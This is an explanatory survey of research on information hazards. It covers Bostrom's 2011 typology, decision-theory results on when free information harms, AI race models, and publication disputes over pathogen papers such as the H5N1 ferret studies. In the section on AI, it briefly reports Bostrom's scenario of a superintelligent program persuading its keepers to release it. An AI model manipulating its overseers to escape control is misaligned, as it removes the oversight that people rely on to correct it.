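# Academic Research on Information Hazards and Its Growth Alongside Advances in AI

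## What an information hazard is, and older debates about dangerous knowledge

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The harm can be trivial, as when a relative lets slip the result of a recorded football match and spoils the suspense for a man who planned to watch it after work. It can also be grave, as when the published genetic sequence of a lethal virus may help someone build and release it. Both examples come from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified such risks. Biologists, ethicists and computer scientists have since built a literature on what to study, what to publish and who should decide.

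Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers any possible harm, without weighing it against the benefits of the knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not imply that anyone should suppress it. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. Information can also be a hazard to only some people. For example, a tip that tells the police where a criminal is hiding is a hazard to the criminal but benefits the public.

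In Bostrom's definition, the danger comes from the dissemination of information, meaning its passage from one person to another. The definition also covers potential dissemination, so an unpublished result in a laboratory notebook can be a hazard because somebody may leak or steal it. The audience can be a single person, such as a burglar who learns when a family will be away. Information can also cause harm without anyone misusing it, as when a dying mother suffers from hearing that her son has died in a war.

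Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes lies and mistakes. He also excludes commands. When a dictator orders an invasion, the harm comes from the order and not from anything his listeners learn about the world.

### Where the term stops

Information hazards differ from misinformation because they must involve true information. If a company tells patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, the false belief harms them, and a correction helps. If a virologist publishes a working protocol for making a pandemic virus, the danger comes from the protocol's accuracy, so there is nothing to correct.

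Commercial secrets are harder to separate. Bostrom counts the loss of a trade secret as a hazard to the firm that loses it, so by the letter of his definition a soft-drink maker whose recipe leaks has suffered one. Biologists and computer scientists who use the term usually have in mind harm to people outside the firm, and a leaked soft-drink recipe does them none. A chemical company's unpublished route to a nerve agent is another matter. The company may guard it purely for profit, yet strangers could die if it got out. (Some researchers who study language models use the same phrase for a model's leaking of private data.)

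Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. It often creates an information hazard. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help both vaccine designers and weapon makers. But some dual-use problems are not information hazards. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a paper on a screening tool for life scientists, gives the example of yeast that converts sugar into opiates. A thief could steal a vial of that yeast without learning anything, so the theft is a dual-use problem but not an information hazard. Publishing the strain's genetic design would be both. Information hazards can also arise outside research, as with the burglar's knowledge that a house is empty.

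Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biological information increasingly worries security specialists more than biological material does.

### How research becomes public, and how people restrict it

Researchers write up a finding as a manuscript and, in many fields, first post it in a public online archive as a preprint. They also send it to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists to criticise it, a step called peer review, and then accepts or rejects it. Many also release their data, computer code and step-by-step laboratory protocols, often in separate archives, so that others can check the work and build on it.

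Preprints weaken an old safeguard, the journal editor's power to refuse a dangerous paper, because they may be public before any editor sees them. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. medRxiv, a server for medical research, used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it relaxed this rule for papers on the Covid-19 virus because doctors and scientists needed to know about its variants quickly.

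Researchers can also choose how much of their work to publish. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, describes a scale of disclosure for software, from the idea through a concept paper, an outline of the code, a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model and the source code, to a finished product. The fewer details researchers share, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work.

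A government that wants to stop publication can classify the work, which confines it to people with official clearance. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until officials formally declassified it. The other legal tool is export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods or technical knowledge abroad. The Dutch government tried to apply it to a study of bird flu. Both tools are exceptions to the norm of open research. Since 1985 US policy has held that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution.

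That leaves much to self-restraint. Authors can omit a method, editors can ask for cuts, and an archive can open its data only to approved applicants, as a British database of patient records already does. But scientists also have a career incentive to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers.

### The debates before 2011

In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to withhold research that could lead to an atomic bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from private papers and interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had wondered since 1933 whether the energy in atoms could be released by a chain reaction, in which each nucleus struck by a particle releases more particles to strike others. He patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, though colleagues suspected that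 he wanted money. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a bomb and to Szilard meant assuming the bomb would work and taking precautions.

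That March, groups in New York and Paris each found that fission releases neutrons, the particles a chain reaction would need. Szilard's circle proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish the date of discovery, but that the journals delay printing them and manuscripts circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, did not. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, needed early publications to raise money, and believed from American news reports that the main facts were already leaking out. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments to uranium.

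A year later, self-censorship worked. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, asked as well. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the published measurement could have corrected the German error.

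By the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded American journal editors to send fission papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee of physicists first. Henry Smyth, in the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was purely voluntary. The war also increased support for it. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

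The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 had learned to join DNA from different species, and they feared that the resulting organisms might escape and cause disease. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched four levels of containment to four levels of risk and asked scientists to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They did not propose to withhold results, and they promised to share safer laboratory strains freely. One participant, Alex Capron, remembers in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that scientists queued at a payphone to pass on the latest advances. Critics later faulted the meeting for ignoring biological warfare and deliberate misuse. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, replied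 that those possibilities were still far off and that the organisers had to deal first with the hazards of experiments people were already planning.

The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) deals entirely with deliberate misuse. Its committee concluded that existing rules might protect laboratory workers and the environment from the organisms being studied but did not address misuse of the resulting knowledge. It named seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full, including experiments that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or help it evade detection. About 400 local biosafety committees would do the first review, and authors and editors would continue to decide what to publish. The committee relied on scientists because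 such judgements are made case by case and require expertise. That reason is fair, but it leaves the decision with people who gain from publishing, and Bostrom later noted that scholars are likely to favour their own field. The committee also conceded that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them.

Philosophers and literary scholars asked more broadly whether some things are better left unknown. Bostrom cites a 1996 study of this theme in myth and literature by the critic Roger Shattuck. Hagendorff separates three grounds on which people have forbidden knowledge: its nature, as in the story of Eve and the apple; the methods needed to gain it, such as cruel experiments on people; and the consequences of making it public. Only the third ground applies to information hazards.

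In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher describes a group he calls the "scientific faithful". They hold that knowledge is valuable in itself and that society, not science, is responsible for how people use it. Kitcher imagines a discovery that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks even the faithful may admit a duty not to pursue such knowledge. But they would add that real research almost never has such clear consequences, so the decision to pursue it should rest on the value of the knowledge.

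Kitcher disagrees, and the real cases that trouble him include research into whether biology explains unequal achievement between sexes, races or classes. His argument, as Eigi explains it in *Two Millian Arguments*, starts from John Stuart Mill's view that individual freedom matters most. Mill's own principle therefore counts against unrestricted inquiry where a field's conclusions are likely to threaten some people's freedom. Kitcher still opposed outright bans, which he expected to make the underlying injustice worse. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* objects that key premises of the argument are unconvincing. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only harm from true findings, but some of the harm that worries Kitcher comes from people accepting poorly supported claims about group differences, which are misinformation if they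 are false.

The physicists were arguing about a secret, the Asilomar scientists about an organism, the National Research Council about a list of experiments, and Kitcher about injustice. None of them had a general term for harm done by true information, so they had no easy way to apply lessons from one field to another. Lists also leave gaps. Lewis and colleagues point out that US policy applied only to work that involved both one of seven listed types of experiment and certain listed organisms, and that hazardous findings can easily arise outside those limits. They also give an example that no list of experiments would cover. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and began its own programme. Bostrom's concept covers that case as readily as a neutron count. But it is broad enough to cover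 the football score too, and the definition alone is not enough to decide which information to restrict.

Seven cases show how scholars have applied and debated the idea. Bostrom's 2011 typology opened the question of how many distinct ways true information can do harm. Papers on dangerous pathogens from 2001 to 2018 set off a dispute over who should decide whether to publish, and at what stage of the research. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in steps, and researchers debated whether delay makes a release safer. Scientists who wrote about AI-designed toxins in 2022 and 2025 had to work out how to warn of a danger without helping anyone cause it. Between 2023 and 2026 others tested whether chatbots help people make biological weapons, which meant measuring how much information helps someone who can already search the internet. Proposals from 2024 to 2026 to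 keep dangerous data out of AI training raised the question of what a model, as opposed to a reader, should be able to learn. Since 2018 AI safety researchers have argued over whether to withhold their own findings, because work meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful.

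## Bostrom's typology of 2011

Bostrom drafted his paper in 2009 and published it in 2011 in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*. He wanted to catalogue the ways true information can do harm and to give people a vocabulary for discussing them. He left open how common or serious the harms are. The catalogue sorts hazards by how the information passes from one person to another and by the harm it does.

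### Six modes of transfer

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a skilled team may be able to work out the details. Proof that something is possible can have the same effect. Once one country has exploded a bomb, others know that it can be done.

An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to information that is already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that works. If a government's experts talk mostly about defence against viruses, the attacker may conclude that viruses are a promising place to look. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

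In a template hazard, someone copies a bad model, often without noticing, as when a teenager picks up the habits of delinquent friends. In a signalling hazard, an action reveals something about the person who performs it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves, so important research may go undone. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, since a vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry report of the same event would not.

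### Kinds of harm

Adversarial risks arise when information strengthens an enemy or a competitor. Bostrom's main example is military research. A country develops a new weapon, the design leaks, and its soldiers face that weapon in the next war. He concludes that a country with a large lead may do better to slow down. If it cannot keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, faster invention only makes wars more destructive sooner.

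Knowledge can also put its holder at a disadvantage. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that knowledge will make a person's threats less credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold may win, because the other driver knows that the blindfolded one can no longer judge when to swerve. Knowledge can also make its holder a target. After Stalin's wife apparently killed herself in 1932, officials blamed appendicitis, and the state later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate.

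Information can leave people worse off by damaging norms and markets, without helping any rival. In one example of a norm hazard, people who learn that corruption is common may stop being honest, because honesty benefits them most when others are honest too. An information asymmetry hazard arises when one side of a deal knows more than the other. Buyers of used cars, for example, offer little because they suspect the seller is hiding a fault, so owners of good cars decline to sell. Insurance and welfare schemes depend on people not knowing who will need them, and Bostrom calls the loss of that shared ignorance an unveiling hazard. Some polite fictions also last only while nobody mentions the truth, as when two men in a small room ignore that one of them has broken wind.

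Other harms depend on false beliefs or on the limits of human minds. Bostrom imagines a man who obeys every line of a scripture. If it contains a command to drink sea water, he is safer not knowing it. Information can also feed a bias. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa, and those who saw a higher number on the wheel tended to give higher estimates. Removing a bias can also do harm, because an inventor with a realistic view of the odds might never start. Some information distracts or tempts people, and some gives them bad role models. A wave of suicides among young men followed the publication of Goethe's novel about young Werther in 1774. Flashing images can trigger epileptic seizures, and irrelevant information can make relevant information hard to find, as when lawyers hand over a mass of documents to hide the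 few incriminating ones.

Knowledge can also spoil something that people value for itself. Bad news makes people sad, and repeated exposure to facts about human wickedness may make them cynical. Bostrom distinguishes these psychological reactions from a "belief-constituted value hazard", in which the knowledge itself makes a life worse, whether or not it causes distress. For example, someone who values privacy may be worse off simply because strangers know their secrets. Embarrassment combines several of these harms. One study found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the Fed began to publish transcripts of their meetings.

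The two remaining groups concern technology. The first covers computer systems, which can fail because of a malicious input or work as intended for a bad purpose. To illustrate such misuse, Bostrom asks how useful a twenty-first-century Stalin would find citizens' old emails and search queries. The second is development hazards, which come from progress in a whole field of knowledge, regardless of rivalries at the time. They include harms from welcome advances, such as overpopulation after a fall in infant mortality.

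One piece of information can fall under several types. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, is a data hazard. The idea that someone could recreate an extinct virus from its sequence is an idea hazard, and a speech naming this virus as the best candidate is an attention hazard, even though the genome is already online. Classified by effect, the sequence is an enemy hazard to a country whose enemy wants a biological weapon. It is also a development hazard to everyone, since an accident or a lone attacker could cause an outbreak without any war. These distinctions matter in practice because deleting the sequence would reduce the data hazard but not the idea hazard.

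### The small place of AI

Artificial intelligence takes up about one of the paper's thirty pages. Bostrom defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it initially controls. He contrasts it with a robot hazard, such as a driverless vehicle that can launch its missiles on its own. He considers a program far more intelligent than people a threat to human survival. Such a program might persuade its keepers to release it even if it could only exchange text with them.

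Bostrom's summary table lists the AI hazard under information technology, but his text removes most of it from that group. A computer virus that infects an AI's operating system still belongs there. Otherwise he treats AI as a development hazard, alongside nuclear physics, biotechnology and nanotechnology, because research in many fields might together produce a dangerous machine. Bostrom does not discuss a program that teaches its users how to make a weapon. The nearest type in his scheme is a system that works as intended but serves a harmful purpose, and his example is surveillance.

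### Two opposed responses

Bostrom lists several ways to deal with a hazard besides suppressing information. People can invest less in discovering the information, present it more safely, or release more of it where the danger lies in partial knowledge. He also warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's essay *The Weapon of Openness*. Kantrowitz argued that people gain status and power from access to secrets, so it is no surprise that they think publication endangers the nation. He also argued that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country militarily stronger.

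The paper ends with two opposed responses to these harms. One is to take them seriously and give up the unquestioning pursuit of truth. Universities and governments would consider which fields to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. Outsiders would take part in those decisions, and democratic preferences would influence research more. The other response is to stay committed to free inquiry because of its historical benefits and the dangers of controlling it. Its supporters can admit that some truths do harm but still believe that people are better off on balance without restrictions.

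Bostrom does not choose between them, but he points out that perhaps the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is itself an information hazard. Norms of truthfulness are fragile, and convenient exceptions might destroy them. Kantrowitz's argument and this norm hazard both count against resorting to secrecy too readily, but neither helps decide whether to publish a particular genome. Even if an official exaggerates a danger to protect her own position, the danger may still be real.

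### When free information cannot hurt

The idea that truth can harm seems to conflict with a basic result in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering free information before a decision never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

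Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The bettor gains a dollar if Red Rum wins and loses a dollar otherwise. Red Rum has an even chance of winning, so betting and not betting both have an expected value of zero. A tipster then offers a free forecast. Half the time he predicts a win, and Red Rum's chance of winning rises to 0.8. The other half he predicts a loss, and the chance of winning falls to 0.2. Someone who bets only after a predicted win expects to gain 60 cents half the time and nothing the other half, or 30 cents on average. If the forecast were useless, the bettor could ignore it and be no worse off.

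The general proof uses the same idea. Write *a* for an act, *p* for an answer the observation might give and *u* for utility. Then

$$\sum_p \Pr(p)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid p]\;\geq\;\max_a E[u(a)].$$

On the left, the person picks the best act for each answer, while on the right she picks one act for all of them. Choosing separately is always at least as good, because she could pick that same act after every answer.

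The proof assumes that the observation requires no money or time, causes no missed opportunities, and does not alter the events that decide whether an act succeeds. It also assumes that the person has the same acts available after looking as before, revises her beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Finally, it assumes that the value of each outcome does not depend on what she knows.

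Many of the hazards that worry biologists and security officials are consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns only the value of information to the person making a decision, not to the other people it affects. An attacker who reads a protocol for making a virus is better off by his own standards, as the theorem implies, but the harm falls on others. The same is true of a competitor who learns a trade secret.

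When knowledge harms the person who gains it, at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In a commitment hazard, other people react to what the person knows. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who can see the road faces an opponent who expects him to swerve. Knowing too much is also dangerous because of how others react. In a biasing hazard, the person does not revise her beliefs correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem can fail for people who forget, think wishfully or take signals at face value. Temptation violates the assumption about choice, because a recovering alcoholic may know what is best and still drink. A spoiler is not free information, because it removes ignorance that the person values. Irrelevant papers are not free either, because someone has to search through them.

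The theorem may fail even for a solitary reasoner without these faults. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which a person can read only to within one position either side. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 52, her evidence leaves 51, 52 and 53. Two of these are odd, so she buys the odd bet and loses. She would lose this way at every position, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people cannot always tell exactly what evidence they have. Bradley and Steele find in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Such cases matter to philosophers of probability, but most practical hazards arise from other people's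 reactions or from ordinary human weakness.

### How public news can hurt everyone

Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that true news can make a whole community worse off because of how people react to it. In a simplified version of his argument, one of two farmers will end the year with wealth of 100 and the other with 0, with equal odds for each. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his wealth, so each additional unit matters less to him than the last, and he dislikes risk.

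If the farmers agree beforehand to pool their wealth, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of about 7.07. But if someone announces the result before they sign the agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. He gets a utility of 10 and his neighbour gets 0, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is 5. A certain wealth of 25 has the same utility, so each farmer would pay up to 25 of his pooled 50 to stop the announcement.

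Good's theorem still holds because the announcement removes an option, the agreement to pool. The theorem also explains why each farmer would still like to learn the result in secret. If one farmer learns it and the other suspects nothing, the first can refuse to pool when he is going to be rich and agree when he is going to be poor. His expected utility rises to about 8.54, while his neighbour's falls to about 3.54.

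In Hirshleifer's model, people trade claims to next year's corn under good and bad conditions. If only one person knows that conditions will be good, he can sell his claims on a bad year at the old prices and finish with 333 units of corn instead of 200. If everybody knows, prices adjust at once, and nobody gains if the people are identical. If people dislike risk and differ in what they own, they would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

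The result depends on timing and on whether anybody can use the news. An announcement does not harm farmers who have already signed their agreement. Hirshleifer also noted that public news is valuable when it arrives in time to change production. People then have to weigh better investment against the loss of insurance.

Economists speak of the "Hirshleifer effect", although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first. Hatchondo cites a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of the relatives interviewed, 57% declined a free test for the gene involved, and one of their reasons was fear of losing health insurance. This is Bostrom's unveiling hazard, and guaranteeing the insurance before people take the test would remedy it without censorship.

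### Knowing a rival's progress

Information about who is ahead in a race can also be dangerous, even if it gives nobody any technical help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have different aims, and an enmity parameter sets how much each minds losing. When enmity is at its maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

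With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities of up to 2, their formulas give zero risk if neither team knows either team's capability, because both choose full safety. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each knows both. A team has a strong reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but little reason if it cannot tell where it stands, because it might already be winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect of knowledge an information hazard. They also found, however, that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

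Their model leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that assumption for a race between two states. They added a measure of decisiveness, *m*, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning:

$$\Pr(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

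where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 65% when *m* is 6. At low decisiveness, cutting corners buys little, so states take fewer risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the order reverses at about *m* = 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, which outweighs the extra danger when states learn they are close. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but it is hard to achieve because a serious competitor usually knows something about its own abilities.

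They illustrate the model with Cold War history. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of a lead in missiles that he did not have, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets four. The Americans were responding to a false belief, and accurate information might have slowed them down. Einstein likewise said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

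These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race, and both models assume that each gain in safety reduces performance by an equal amount. The cases do show why the same disclosure could calm one AI race and speed up another. When an AI company publishes its progress, the danger falls if its rivals learn that they are too far behind to catch up, and rises if they learn that they have almost caught up.

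### Whether the concept is too broad

Bostrom's typology includes examples as varied as smallpox, spoilers and flatulence, so it is open to the objection that it is too broad to guide anyone. One reader made this objection in a comment on an explanatory post by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies risks to humanity's survival. The reader wrote that the concept would be "rather vacuous" if all basic research might count as an information hazard, and suggested measuring how far a piece of research is from a concrete harm.

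Bostrom could fairly reply that he set out to supply a vocabulary and said that policy would need further work. The post written on behalf of Convergence Analysis recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and it advises against calling all of biology an information hazard. It also notes that people mostly use the term for large-scale dangers, where it is most useful.

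The reply does not fully answer the objection. A term that covers both a film spoiler and a pandemic doesn't indicate the scale of the harm, and an official who wants secrecy can use it for either. The separate types are more helpful than the general term because they have different remedies. Withholding a method may reduce a data hazard but not an idea hazard. More disclosure can correct an information asymmetry, and insurance can prevent an unveiling hazard. But an editor cannot use the types to judge how likely a harm is or how much benefit would justify it.

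Another dispute is whether to judge information hazards by the evidence available at the time or by the outcome. Convergence Analysis holds that a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, because the definition refers to risk. Someone who judges by results would call the same paper a false alarm. Bostrom's remarks on the atomic bomb support judging by the evidence available at the time. He thinks the fear that Hitler would get a bomb first was reasonable, although it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman likewise thought his decision to join the American project had been reasonable, but he blamed himself for not reconsidering it once it was clear that Germany had failed.

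Judging beforehand fits the definition better, and it is the only method an editor can use before printing a paper. It also fits Good's theorem, which concerns expectations. A free tip on a horse, for example, can be worth hearing and still turn out wrong. But judging beforehand makes warnings hard to check. If no harm follows, the person who gave the warning can say that the risk was real and everyone was lucky. Two experts who both reason well can also disagree about the same paper because they have different evidence.

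## Pathogen research papers, 2001 to 2018

Biologists were the first to apply the idea of an information hazard to particular papers. Four pieces of research that appeared between 2001 and 2018, on three viruses and a toxin, started arguments about whether anyone should have done the work and how much of it journals should publish. At the time, officials and editors mostly called the problem dual-use research. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues reexamined the first three cases as information hazards.

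### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had genetically altered the mousepox virus and that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected before vaccination eradicated it. Readers worried that someone could make the same change to smallpox and defeat the vaccine.

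The Australian government thought it safer to publish, because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Critics said that information about manipulating smallpox could only do harm. A second group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

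The second group's complaint weakens the case for secrecy as well as the case for the experiment. If competent virologists could have predicted the result, a competent attacker could have too, and withholding the paper would have protected people only from less skilled attackers.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but 454 of the 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases by early 2018 ended in death. In 2011 two teams found that altered versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu passes between people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Fouchier announced his result at a conference that September and, according to *Principals,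 Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts with no power to stop publication, to review both. In December 2011 the board voted, unanimously according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, against printing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that it was preparing a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

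In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to withhold the data but release the idea that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The idea was also a warning, because nobody had previously known whether this was possible. The board's chair, Paul Keim, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that publishing the shortened papers quickly could have helped persuade policymakers to strengthen defences against flu.

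In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). US agencies that conducted or funded such research promised to observe it too.

The board's plan required a system for sharing the missing details, and none existed. Twenty-two experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February. They agreed that nobody could set one up quickly, and most preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. Only Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).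 American policy also made a compromise harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the government's 1985 directive on fundamental research provided only for open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories.

At the end of March the board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning of both sides, who had read Fouchier's revised manuscript and questioned him. The majority thought that the mutations in the paper did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that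 they did, and that someone could misuse the paper in the near term.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that health officials who knew which mutations mattered could watch for them in birds and other animals, and choose better strains for vaccines. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract officials from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The majority also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding information they needed for public health.

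One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. He wrote that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, and that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke. Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP, which reported his criticisms in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official rejected the charge and said that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

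The reversal is weak evidence that the experts had come to see the details as harmless. The board had new data and revised papers, but it also had fewer options. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that officials had in effect removed the option of a shortened paper, so members had to vote for full publication or none. Kenneth Berns, another member, similarly said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board could not make redaction work because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job.

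The US government accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

### A toxin that others could not check

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is one of the most poisonous substances known. In October 2013 a team under Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported "type H", the first new form in more than 40 years, in a sample from a sick baby. The team found that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to print the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed because no treatment seemed to exist. One of those editors and another specialist told CIDRAP that they knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons (*Scientists find new botulinum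 toxin, withhold genetic details*).

Arnon was also reluctant to hand over the bacterium itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). At a meeting in May 2012, federal officials asked for the strain to test whether the national stockpile of antitoxin would work against it. The CDC received it in January 2014. A CDC official who spoke to NPR understood that the meeting had not recommended withholding the sequence. Researchers elsewhere could not check the claim. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

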